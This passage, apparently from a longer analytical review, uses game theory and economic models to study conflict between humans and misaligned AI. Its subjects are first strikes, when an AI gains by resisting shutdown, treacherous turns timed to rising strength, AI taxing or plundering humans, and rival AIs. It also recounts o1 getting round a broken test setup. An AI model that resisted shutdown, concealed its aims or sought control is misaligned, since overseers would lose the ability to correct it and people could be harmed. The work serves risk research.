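Either side might strike first because winning is valuable and because attacking has an advantage over defending. The damage from fighting makes conflict wasteful but gives neither side a reason to start one. The advantage of attacking is more doubtful than the value of winning. It is plausible while the AI runs only on its maker's computers, since the company could delete it in seconds and the AI could do little afterwards. It is less plausible once the AI has copies on thousands of servers. Humans are also spread across the planet, so a first strike by either side might leave the other able to fight back.

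### How property law produces the payoffs

The law already allows an owner to delete or retrain an AI, and Salib and Goldstein explain why a company would usually want to. An employee with unusual goals can pursue them after work and pay for them out of wages. But a company owns all of an AI's time and everything it earns, so any computing power the AI spends on its own goals is a loss to the company. If 40 percent of a model's goals overlap with the company's and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company will replace it, just as software firms replace versions with bugs.

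In the game, if the AI holds back and humans attack, the AI gets nothing and humans get their highest payoff, because they can give its computers to a model that serves them better. The AI has the same reason to attack humans, since it would rather have the computers for itself. Defeating only the company that owns it would not make the AI safe, because the police and the government would side with the company.

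A company might delete an AI even when humanity as a whole would do better to leave it alone because, as in the race to build AI, the company gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk.

The peaceful outcome is the weakest part of the game. For an AI to get its payoff of 3,000 there, its owner would have to let it pursue its own goals on expensive computers. No company has a reason to do that today, and nobody has yet offered to. Salib and Goldstein want to create this arrangement by giving AIs legal rights that would make trade worth more than attack.

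### When holding back can be the better choice

Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the conflict. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, which makes it a good test for a proposed legal reform, but that doesn't show that humans and AI would be in one. Which game they are in depends on whether a side that attacks alone does better than it would in peace, and whether a side under attack does better by fighting back than by giving in.

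| | Better to fight when attacked | Better to give way when attacked |
|---|---|---|
| A lone attack pays more than peace | Prisoner's dilemma: both attack | Chicken: each wants the other to give way |
| Peace pays more than a lone attack | Stag hunt: both attack or both hold back | No conflict: neither has a reason to attack |

If a lone attacker gets 2,000 instead of 5,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt, like the choice between limited and total war in the previous section. Peace and war are then both stable.

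The more a lone attacker would get, the more trust peace requires. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the same payoffs divided by a thousand, and notes that the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the lone attacker's payoff rises to equal the payoff from peace. Peace becomes fragile well before the two payoffs are equal.

| Payoff to a lone attacker | How likely the other side must be to hold back for restraint to pay |
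|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 33 percent |
| 2,000 | More than 50 percent |
| 2,500 | More than 67 percent |
| 2,900 | More than 91 percent |
| 3,000 or more | Restraint never pays |

The winner's need for the loser is the main thing that would lower this payoff. An AI that could keep up only 30 percent of its output without human cooperation would gain little by defeating the people who run its power stations. Humans who relied on an AI to run their hospitals would also lose by deleting it. But this dependence has to be mutual. If the AI could still get 5,000 by attacking alone, humans would expect it to attack and would attack as well, even if they preferred peace. As robots took over more human work, a stag hunt could therefore turn into a conflict that neither side could avoid.

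Retaliation could also make a lone attack less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about rivals racing to build advanced AI, gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by striking and another 10 if the enemy retaliates. For the attacker to gain on average, victory must be worth more than about 2.2 units if the strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy, more than 12 if the chance is 50 percent, and more than 100 if it is 10 percent.

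Humans might threaten to retaliate against an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt an AI more than people, since most everyday computing uses other hardware. The threat might not deter an AI much, though, because the chips it already had could last for years.

There is little evidence about how AI systems would behave in a stag hunt. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairs of simulated players learned to cooperate, but pairs of AI players always settled on the safer, worse outcome. *NetworkGames* (2025) tested language models given different personalities. The models cooperated about 53 percent of the time, although cooperation was the better choice with any partner who cooperated more than a third of the time. The players in these studies had nothing real at stake, so the results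 are a poor guide to a struggle for survival, but they suggest we shouldn't expect AIs to find the peaceful outcome just because it is better for everyone.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a game with one turn each is too simple to represent humans and advanced AI. Over the many turns of a real relationship, each side could test the other with small acts of cooperation and punish small betrayals. But the paper points out that even developers cannot see what an AI is trying to achieve, and that an AI has no way to respond when humans break their side of a bargain. A side destroyed by a betrayal also could not punish it.

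The danger is different in Chicken, a game named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a lone attacker again gets 5,000, but a victim that gives way keeps 1,000 and a war leaves both sides with nothing. Each side would then give way if it were sure the other would attack, so each gains by convincing the other that it will never give way. An AI might set up hidden copies that would retaliate automatically. Humans might arrange for data centres to lose power unless someone regularly confirmed that all was well. Either threat might prevent an attack, but if both sides made one, a false alarm could start a war that neither wanted.

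Whether the game is chicken depends on what happens to the side that gives way. An AI might accept defeat if its owner would store its weights and perhaps run it again later. An AI that expected permanent deletion would have nothing to gain by giving way, and neither would humans who expected extinction.

### When an AI would gain by fighting

These games take the payoffs as given, including how much an AI would lose by leaving humans in control. Saklakov (2026) calculates that loss in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In each period, the AI earns r, which measures how far it advances its own goal. As long as humans are in control, they have a probability q of shutting it down for good in each period. As before, β stands for patience, here the AI's.

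An AI that stays under human control earns r now. It earns r next period only if it survives, so that period is worth β(1 − q)r today. The period after that is worth β²(1 − q)²r, and so on, for a total of r/(1 − β(1 − q)).

An AI that fights gives up this period's earnings and takes a one-off loss of C. From the next period on, it earns r every period, and nobody can switch it off. Fighting is therefore worth βr/(1 − β) − C.

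Suppose that β is 0.99 and q is 0.01. Staying is worth 50.25r and fighting is worth 99r − C, so the AI gains by fighting if C is below 48.75r. It would give up almost 49 periods of earnings to remove a 1 percent risk because the risk returns in every period and cuts the value of its future by about half, from 100r to 50.25r.

| Patience (β) | Chance of shutdown per period (q) | Value of staying | Value of fighting, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
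|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25r | 99r | 48.75r |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26r | 9r | 3.74r |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33r | 1r | None |

The least patient AI in the table would not fight even if fighting were free, because it cares more about this period's earnings than about a secure future. Building impatient AIs might therefore help prevent a fight, but Saklakov notes that such AIs might be bad at long-term tasks, which are among the most valuable things an AI could do.

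Saklakov models an aligned AI by making the cost, C, so large that no gain could outweigh it. This cost includes harm to people, which the AI counts as its own loss. An AI with the kind of scruples Thorstad describes might therefore refuse to fight even when it could gain a lot at little risk to itself.

### An AI that might lose

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which fits only a high-power AI. The calculations in the rest of this section extend Saklakov's model and are not in the paper. In them, the AI wins with probability w and gets nothing if it loses. If fighting also lowers the AI's payoff by C whether it wins or loses, fighting is worth wβr/(1 − β) − C.

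With β at 0.99, q at 0.01 and no cost of fighting, fighting is worth 99wr to the AI. The AI gains by fighting only if this exceeds 50.25r, so w must be above about 0.51. A cost of 20r would raise the threshold to about 0.71. A moderate-power AI could therefore want to be free of human control and still do better by leaving humans in charge.

The threshold depends heavily on how likely humans are to shut the AI down. The table keeps β at 0.99 and C at zero.

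| Chance of shutdown per period (q) | Value of staying | Chance of winning needed to fight (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 91r | 0.92 |
| 1 percent | 50.25r | 0.51 |
| 5 percent | 16.8r | 0.17 |
| 10 percent | 9.2r | 0.09 |
| 100 percent | 1r | 0.01 |

An AI that knew it would be gone after this period would fight even if its chance of winning were barely above 1 percent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point without the numbers: an AI that is about to be replaced may act even if it is unsure its plan will work. Companies often announce in advance when they will retire a model. This notice helps customers, but it could be dangerous if the model were misaligned and had some chance of escaping.

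The model also assumes that the AI earns as much after a takeover as before. If people refused to work for it afterwards, it would keep only the fraction θ of its output that doesn't depend on them. With q back at 1 percent, wθ would have to be above 0.51 for the AI to fight, so an AI that could produce only half its output alone would not fight even if it were certain to win. Property law could make an AI more willing to fight. If it could spend only a tenth of its output on its own goals while a company owned it, staying would be worth only about 5r, and a 5 percent chance of winning would be enough for it to fight.

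### Why an unsure AI may wait

In the original model, an AI should fight at once or never, because waiting gains it nothing and exposes it to more risk of shutdown. Saklakov acknowledges that this would change if the AI's chance of success grew over time.

Suppose an AI has a 60 percent chance of winning now and will have a 95 percent chance in ten periods. With β at 0.99, q at 0.01 and no cost, fighting now is worth 59.4r. Waiting ten periods and then fighting is worth about 86r, even allowing for the roughly one in ten chance that humans shut it down first. The AI should therefore wait, even though its chance of winning is already above 0.51.

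A small rise in the AI's chance of winning is enough to make waiting worthwhile. If its chance is 60 percent, the AI gains by waiting one more period as long as that chance will rise by at least about 0.2 percentage points. At 90 percent, it needs a rise of about 0.8 points. An AI that was still improving quickly might therefore put off an attack until it was almost sure to win.

In the meantime, the AI would behave well, like the waiting revolutionaries in Karnofsky's comparison. Researchers call it a treacherous turn when such an AI stops pretending to share human goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the AI acting suddenly and on every front at once, after it decides it is strong enough to overcome human resistance. The calculations above support that picture for an AI that feels safe and expects to grow stronger. An AI that expected to be deleted next week might act much earlier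 and fail, which would at least give humans a warning.

### How fear makes an attack more likely

Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting, because humans who saw that it had nothing to lose would shut it down first. This assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but Saklakov warns that checking a complex AI's incentives could require an impractical amount of computation. That result concerns the hardest cases, so tests might still work on particular systems, but humans would often have to guess at an AI's incentives before acting.

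Humans who wrongly expect an AI to attack could cause the attack they were trying to prevent. For example, an AI with a 30 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent risk of shutdown in each period does better by staying under human control. If worried officials raised that risk to 5 percent, the AI would gain by fighting, because a 17 percent chance of winning would now be enough. The officials might then believe they had been right about the AI.

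Humans could avoid this by shutting the AI down at once, without a period of growing threats, if they were confident that they could reach every copy. They could also reassure the AI by lowering the risk that they would shut it down. If that risk were 0.1 percent, the AI would need a 92 percent chance of winning before it gained by fighting. But a misaligned AI that was still growing stronger could use that safety to wait until its chance reached 92 percent. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first, as one side does whenever power is shifting.

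## Whether a stronger AI would spare humans

Athens destroyed Melos, but it spared most of the islands in its empire and collected tribute from them. An AI that had beaten humanity, or was so strong that nobody dared to resist it, would have a similar choice. Its decision would depend on whether people were worth more to it than the land and energy they used, and on whether it cared about them for their own sake.

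### Why winning need not mean harming

Bales argues that people often conclude too quickly that humans will lose power if AI gains it. Power to do things can grow without anyone losing any. If a researcher cures cancer, for example, she gets rich and her patients can do more too. Illegitimate control over other people, however, always comes at someone's expense. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to want the power to do things, so anyone who predicts harm still has to explain why it would gain or use that power at humans' expense.

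An AI might want power over people so that it could use their labour, or so that they couldn't switch it off or build a rival. Bales notes that both reasons apply only to an AI in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, because a weaker AI could not control people and a much stronger one might have no use for their work and nothing to fear from them. An AI that improved gradually would probably pass through the zone, and it might seize control then and lose interest in people later. Even inside the zone, an AI might do better by hiring people than by conquering them, because they would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

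But an AI could also ruin people without wanting to control them, by taking the farmland, minerals or electricity they live on. It could want those things whether or not people were useful or threatening. Bales thinks this danger depends mostly on the scope of the AI's goals. An AI that has to give advice on one share trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one that wants to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

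### What other species suggest

Humans live alongside millions of weaker species, which is some evidence of what the strong do when little restrains them. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez finds this evidence reassuring. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but need them to pollinate crops. Humans also find it easier to avoid jellyfish than to exterminate them, and hardly notice plankton. Brennan-Marquez adds that greater ability alone would not make an AI more likely to exterminate people, because it could also avoid them or cooperate with them more easily.

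The point about ability is fair, but counting species understates how much the strong harm the weak. Humans ignore plankton because they have had little use for most of the open ocean. Where humans have wanted the same land as other species, as in the rainforests, they have often destroyed those species without meaning to.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, suggests that an invasive species is a better comparison for superintelligent AI than a predator. A predator has to leave some of its prey alive or it would starve. An invasive species competes with native ones and may not need them at all. AI companies are designing systems to do the work that humans do, which puts AI in the position of an invasive species. The paper also argues that negotiation relies on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons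 can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but that reason disappears if one of them finds a safe way to win. An AI that was growing stronger would likewise lose this reason to keep a deal with humans if it found a safe way to defeat them.

Unlike weeds, humans can bargain, and an AI could notice gains from cooperation that no plant or animal would. But those gains may not last. Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships in nature survive because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the work it had needed them for.

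Brennan-Marquez thinks even domestication by an AI might not be a catastrophe, since a domestic cat doesn't have to spend its energy looking for food. But a cat's owner also decides whether it will have kittens, and people in that position would have lost control of their future even if they were well fed.

### Why an AI might tax people instead of robbing them

An AI with no interest in human welfare might still keep people alive for what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If governments can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than the theft would, the AI will buy the zinc. Thompson then considers an AI that no government can punish. If it has rivals, people can limit its thefts by moving to one that takes less, but without rivals they can't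 escape it.

Even then, the AI may gain by leaving humans something. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied dictators. A bandit who robs a village only once will take everything, but one who stays and robs it every year does better by taking only part, because villagers who expect to lose their whole harvest will plant less.

Suppose the AI can take everything now and get S, but will then get only s in each later period, because people who expect to lose everything produce little. If it instead takes only part, as a tax, it gets T in every period, where T is smaller than S but larger than s. If the AI's discount factor is β, with a higher β meaning more patience, taking everything is worth S + βs/(1 − β) and taxing is worth T/(1 − β). Taxing is at least as good if β ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

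If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, β must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

| AI's patience (β) | Value of taking everything | Value of taxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 300 |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 3,000 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan. He warns that making AIs impatient, as some researchers have proposed, could backfire. In Saklakov's calculations, the least patient AI gained nothing by fighting, which seemed to support the proposal. Both can be right, because impatience makes an AI less likely to seize power but more destructive if it already has power.

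The AI's control over people also has to be secure. If an AI with a β of 0.99 had a one-in-four chance in each period of losing everything to a rebellion or a rival, it would value the next period at only 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74, and would take everything immediately. Humans who kept trying to overthrow the AI might therefore make it more brutal.

Thompson calls a secure, patient ruler a "rational autocrat". Such a ruler might even bind itself to a fixed tax so that people would dare to produce more. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that an AI that owned people would feed them, educate them and treat their illnesses if that raised their output enough. But this incentive gives little protection to people who will never produce as much as they consume, such as those too old or ill to work.

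### Selling to an AI that would rather steal

Thompson's last case is an AI that expects to deal with humans only once, so it gains nothing by keeping them productive. He adapts economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

Humans move first. If they produce a large surplus of zinc, the AI will steal it all. If they produce only enough for their own needs, there is almost nothing to steal. The AI can then ignore them and do something else, or it can pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. They will deliver, because if they don't, the AI will take what little they have.

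Let E be what the AI gains from a purchase and I what it gains by ignoring humans. The zinc arrives one period after the AI agrees to pay, so the purchase is worth βE, where β is the AI's discount factor. The AI pays in advance if β is at least I/E. For example, if E is 60 and I is 40, β must be at least 2/3. Humans then get the full benefit of trade, even though the AI would have robbed them if they had stockpiled the zinc before it paid.

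The idea is ingenious and doesn't depend on a government or lasting relationship, but it requires nearly everyone to produce only for their own needs. Eight billion people could not switch to doing this without terrible hardship, because modern cities depend on large stocks of food and fuel. An AI that could take anything could also force people to work by threatening them, which the model excludes in this case.

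The most serious difficulty is that an AI doesn't have to wait for people to produce zinc if it can take the mine. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might harm people as a side effect of its work, for instance through pollution, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. But an AI that needs nothing from people has little reason to accept anything they could offer.

### When human work is no longer worth its cost

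Mohseni works out when people would no longer be worth the resources they use to an AI that doesn't care about them. He measures how well off humans are on a scale from 0 to 1. If AI makes resources five times as productive for humans, a share x of the world's resources brings them to 1 − e^(−5x). Before AI, they had all the resources at ordinary productivity, so they were at 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, a fifth of the resources returns them to that level, so the restoring share, x_h, is 0.2.

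An AI that leaves humans a fifth of the resources keeps 80 percent of its output. If it takes everything, people stop cooperating and it is left with only the fraction θ of that output that it can produce alone. So it will leave them a fifth only if θ is below 0.8. More generally, exchange can keep humans at their pre-AI baseline only if the share they need for that, x_h, is below 1 − θ.

| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share it would leave humans | How well off that makes them, compared with before AI |
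|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 145 percent |
| 0.7 | 30 percent | 123 percent |
| 0.8 | 20 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.9 | 10 percent | 62 percent |
| 1 | Nothing | 0 percent |

The AI's capability doesn't affect whether it would spare humans, because doubling what it achieves with each unit of resources doubles its output both with humans and without them.

If humans can also destroy a share c of the AI's output in a fight, the limit on x_h rises to 1 − θ + c. A fully independent AI would then leave them a fifth of the resources only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. It would do so only to avoid a fight, and would do better if humans didn't exist.

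The AI may also give people less than the most it would be willing to give. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it will pay people only enough to keep them working, or as much as they could keep if talks failed. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values in his model. In 62 percent of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but when the AI did not care about people, the two sides reached such a deal in only 37 percent. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities, but the gap shows how much bargaining power matters.

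Thompson sets a lower standard, asking only whether humans would escape total plunder. A heavily taxed humanity could meet that standard but not Mohseni's. They disagree more deeply about whether human output will stay worth having. In the tax example, an AI that has robbed everyone gets only 10 in each later period because nothing replaces the work people have stopped doing. If it had machines that could run the mines, it would get more, so it would have to be more patient to prefer taxing to robbing.

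| What the AI gets per period after taking everything (s) | Patience needed for taxing to pay (β) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | Taxing never pays |

A patient AI that foresaw people's work losing its value would tax them until then and take everything afterward. A ruler who expects such a loss might also take more before it happens. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, which gave him a reason to keep its people productive. But his agents took hostages and burned villages to force people to gather wild rubber, and many historians think millions died. Rubber plantations elsewhere were about to make wild rubber much less valuable, which gave him a reason to take as much as he could before then.

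### Whether comparative advantage would protect people

Thompson expects human work to keep its value because of comparative advantage, which explains why trade can help both sides even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay from his Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One country needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Another needs 10 hours to make either batch. To have 30 of each without trading, the first must work 26 hours and the second 50. Suppose instead that the first makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, the second makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both still have 30 of each, but the first works only 25 hours and the second 45.

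By the same logic, an AI that was better than people at mining might still leave the mining to them, because it would gain more by spending its time designing spacecraft.

Yudkowsky objects that the principle of comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the other side's land. Suppose the people in a valley produce goods worth 10 to the AI, while its own machines could produce goods worth 50 there. The AI would gain by trading with the people if the valley were securely theirs, but it would gain more by removing them. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade. Mohseni makes the same point with his model. Comparative advantage shows that people add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1, but the AI gains by sparing them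 only if what they add is worth more than the share of resources they use.

A superintelligence would not have to do its own mining, because it could build simple machines for that. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, thinks well-paid human jobs could survive because the total amount of AI will be limited, unless energy is all it takes to make more computing power. In that case, it could be profitable to starve people and use their energy for AI. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect work for humans as long as something protects what they own, but it doesn't give much reason to think an unrestrained AI would leave them anything.

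### How much the AI would have to care

Once exchange fails, people depend on the AI caring about them. In Mohseni's model, the AI's payoff is (1 − α) times what it achieves of its own goal plus α times how well off humans are, where α is its alignment weight. Each unit of resources adds κ to what the AI achieves of its own goal, so leaving humans the restoring share x_h lowers that achievement by κx_h and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.63. A fully independent AI will prefer this to taking everything only if α is above κx_h/(κx_h + 0.63).

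An AI may care enough to prefer that arrangement to leaving humans nothing, yet prefer to give them a little less than their restoring share, because the first resources people receive help them more than the last. The right-hand column of the table gives the weight needed when the AI has all the bargaining power and can choose how much to give. As before, x_h is 0.2.

| AI's capability (κ) | Least alignment weight needed (α) | Weight needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
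|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

An alignment weight depends on the units in which we measure human well-being and the AI's goal, so a weight of 0.97 doesn't mean the AI is 97 percent of the way to perfect alignment. But in any units, the more the AI can do for its own goal with each acre, the more it has to care about people to leave them the acre.

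An AI's concern for humans also protects them less if the AI cares about an imperfect measure of their welfare. Mohseni considers an AI that learned to care about such a measure in training. If half of the measure follows welfare and the other half never changes, a weight of 0.97 on the measure has the same effect as a weight of about 0.94 on welfare itself, which is too little for an AI with a κ of 100 to spare humans.

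### Whether an AI would ever have enough

The need for near-perfect alignment depends on Mohseni's explicit assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable. This means that as the AI becomes more capable, each extra unit of resources becomes more valuable to it, without limit, compared with what the same unit does for humans. When he repeated his calculations without this assumption, none of the AIs needed a weight as high as 0.9. Even in the worst cases for humans, where the AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do people great harm, the typical weight needed fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

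Yudkowsky argues that companies will build insatiable AIs because they want to make money. If OpenAI made an AI that wandered into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Solving hard problems also takes persistence. A strong chess program fights for every pawn, and it would take extra work to make an equally strong one that gave up pawns easily. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking puzzle in 2024, the program the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a gap in the test setup and started a new copy of the program with a command to reveal the answer.

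That example shows persistence but not unlimited goals, since the puzzle required nothing more once o1 had the answer. Most of the work people give to AI agents has a similar endpoint, and a system could pursue one limited task after another with great determination without ever seeking control of the whole planet. We don't yet know whether training on such tasks produces limited goals or broader ones that only look limited while the AI has little power.

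A limited goal might also fail to limit an AI's use of resources. An AI whose only goal was to keep one factory running could keep adding guards and backups to make failure slightly less likely. Bales avoids this problem by counting a goal as narrow only if the AI is indifferent to tiny improvements in its chance of success. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a harder-working one to do its job. Even if most superintelligences were easily satisfied, a single insatiable one could keep expanding unless the others stopped it.

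The premise that AIs would have insatiable goals is therefore plausible but far from established. Engineers might be able to make it false by training AIs to want limited things. That could be easier than making them care about people in almost exactly the right way, though nobody yet knows how to check whether such training has worked.

### Whether humans would be cheap to keep

A common objection is that a superintelligence would have so many resources that it would hardly miss those needed to spare humans, since only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, won't send a stranger $77, although that is the same fraction of his wealth. He argues that an AI that cared nothing for people would likewise take the Earth's sunlight, even if it could easily do without it.

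An AI that cared even slightly about humans, perhaps because of its training, might spare them, since it would give up very little by doing so. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. A reply to the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly estimates that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

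This seems to contradict Mohseni's conclusion that a powerful AI would need to be almost perfectly aligned. Which conclusion holds depends on how much the AI values each additional planet. If it values its billionth planet as much as its first, sparing the Earth means giving up one planet's worth of paperclips no matter how many planets it owns, and it will do so only if it values people more than those paperclips. If each extra planet matters less to it than the one before, as each extra million matters less to most rich people, it would lose almost nothing it values by giving up one planet in ten billion, and slight concern for humans may be enough. That concern would also have to be for the people who are already alive, because an AI that vaguely liked human beings might prefer to replace the existing ones with something it liked better.

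Economic growth could also reduce the resources needed to keep people alive. If AI made resources more productive in human hands as fast as its own capability grew, x_h would shrink as κ rose. With both productivity and capability at 100 times their original levels, x_h would be 0.01 and the alignment weight would have to be above about 0.61. That threshold would be the same if both reached a million times their original levels. Mohseni accepts this, but doubts that human needs can shrink forever, since people will always need some food, land and energy. He also points out that growth doesn't give a fully independent AI a reason to use even a small amount of resources on people if it has no concern for them.

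### Whether the AI would leave people alone

The AI might be able to get everything it wanted without taking or damaging what people have. Mohseni agrees that humans would then be no worse off than before AI, even if the AI neither needed nor cared about them. But the AI could make them worse off without a war, by outbidding them for what they need, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Space makes peaceful separation easier to imagine. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People might live well on Earth but have no say in nearly everything that happens in the universe. He thinks even a selfish AI might accept this arrangement if humans had weapons that could survive a first strike and do terrible damage in return.

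The AI's first factories and power stations would be on Earth, though. Redwood Research expects unrestrained industrial growth to kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by heating the planet until the oceans boiled. An AI that cared slightly about people might still let this happen if it were very impatient, or if it were racing other AIs to expand and could not risk slowing down. An AI might also keep people alive in shelters while it used up the rest of the planet.

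Many people could die before any of this, because killing them might make a takeover more likely to succeed. Taking all these dangers together, one researcher guesses in a Redwood Research post that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. The researcher calls the post "low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. Levin disagrees with these numbers and thinks a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. He argues that people would notice what was happening to their planet and fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth. If he is right, an AI's slight concern for humans might not protect them, because an AI that would have used a few resources to keep peaceful humans alive might not accept the risk of keeping hostile ones alive.

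Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm humans who cared only about what they consumed. But many people would also want to be able to correct the AI when it went wrong, which it would have some reason to resist. Suppose humans value this control as much as their consumption, and full control gives them a 50 percent chance of correcting the AI. An AI that would otherwise achieve its goal completely would then need an alignment weight of at least 0.5 to accept their control. If better oversight raised that chance to 90 percent, the weight would have to be at least 0.64, because the AI would have more to lose by letting people correct it.

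## Whether rival AIs would protect humans

An AI that no human could stop might still be restrained by other AIs. States have relied on rivalries of this kind for protection for centuries. When one state becomes strong enough to dominate the others, they tend to join forces against it, and a weak state may survive because none of its powerful neighbours will let another take it. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence in the nineteenth century partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. Scholars of international relations call this arrangement a balance of power. If there were several superintelligent AIs and none could dominate the rest, humans might survive among them in the same way.

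But Russia, Prussia and Austria also kept a balance of power, and between 1772 and 1795 they did so by dividing Poland among themselves until nothing was left of it. Each made sure the other two didn't gain too much, but this didn't protect Poland.

### One AI or many

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first AI able to seize power would end up without rivals. They assume that it would want to disable its rivals permanently before they could interfere with its plans, and that they would try to prepare a defence before it attacked. The first AI wins if the time it needs to attack is shorter than its lead over the second AI plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence.

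If the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, the leading AI has 18 days to attack. An attack that takes about 30 days will almost certainly finish too late. If the second AI is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days, the leader will almost certainly win.

The lag favours the attacker, since the second AI has to make up lost time before it can defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacking may also be quicker than defending, at least in a cyberwar where both sides have committed few resources. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker needs only one. A defender with enough resources to find nearly every flaw removes this advantage.

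The leading AI might hold back even if it could win. It would have little reason to hold back if a failed attack did it no harm, but its rivals might punish it, for example by refusing to trade. An AI that didn't know whether it was ahead would have more reason to defend itself, because another AI might already be preparing to attack. Having more rivals would also help deter an attack. An AI with a 90 percent chance of beating any one rival would have only about a 35 percent chance of beating all ten of its rivals, if the outcomes were independent.

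Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several AIs because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware limits how fast an AI can grow, and the leading competitors are close together. These are good reasons if progress stays gradual, but faster progress could make a small lead decisive. A two-month lead would help an AI much more if it could prepare an attack in a week than if it needed a year.

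### Whether numbers would make humans safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with many AIs than with one. They reason from an example in which each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humans. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a hundred AIs survive, about ten should be aligned, and they could defend human interests or bring humans into an alliance. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single project would be a single point of failure and would probably spend less on testing its AIs for deception than many separate developers would.

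The thought experiment works only if the AIs are aligned or misaligned independently. Companies train their models on similar data by similar methods, so one mistake could affect them all. A 10 percent chance of alignment might then mean a 10 percent chance that nearly all the AIs are aligned and a 90 percent chance that hardly any are, in which case a hundred AIs would be no safer than one.

Some recent experiments suggest that AI agents behave more alike than people. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents received the same warning before choosing a road. The agents tended to react similarly, while people's reactions varied. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did.

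*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine identical agents that did best when they didn't all make the same choice. With one model, Sol, the groups completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to about 5.1. Because the agents were copies, the result is a better guide to how one company's AIs would behave than to how rivals from different companies would. Still, copies of the same AI might not balance each other's power at all.

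Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that encouraging more AI projects also makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous AIs, and harder to find and disable the ones that exist.

### Leaving an AI that takes too much

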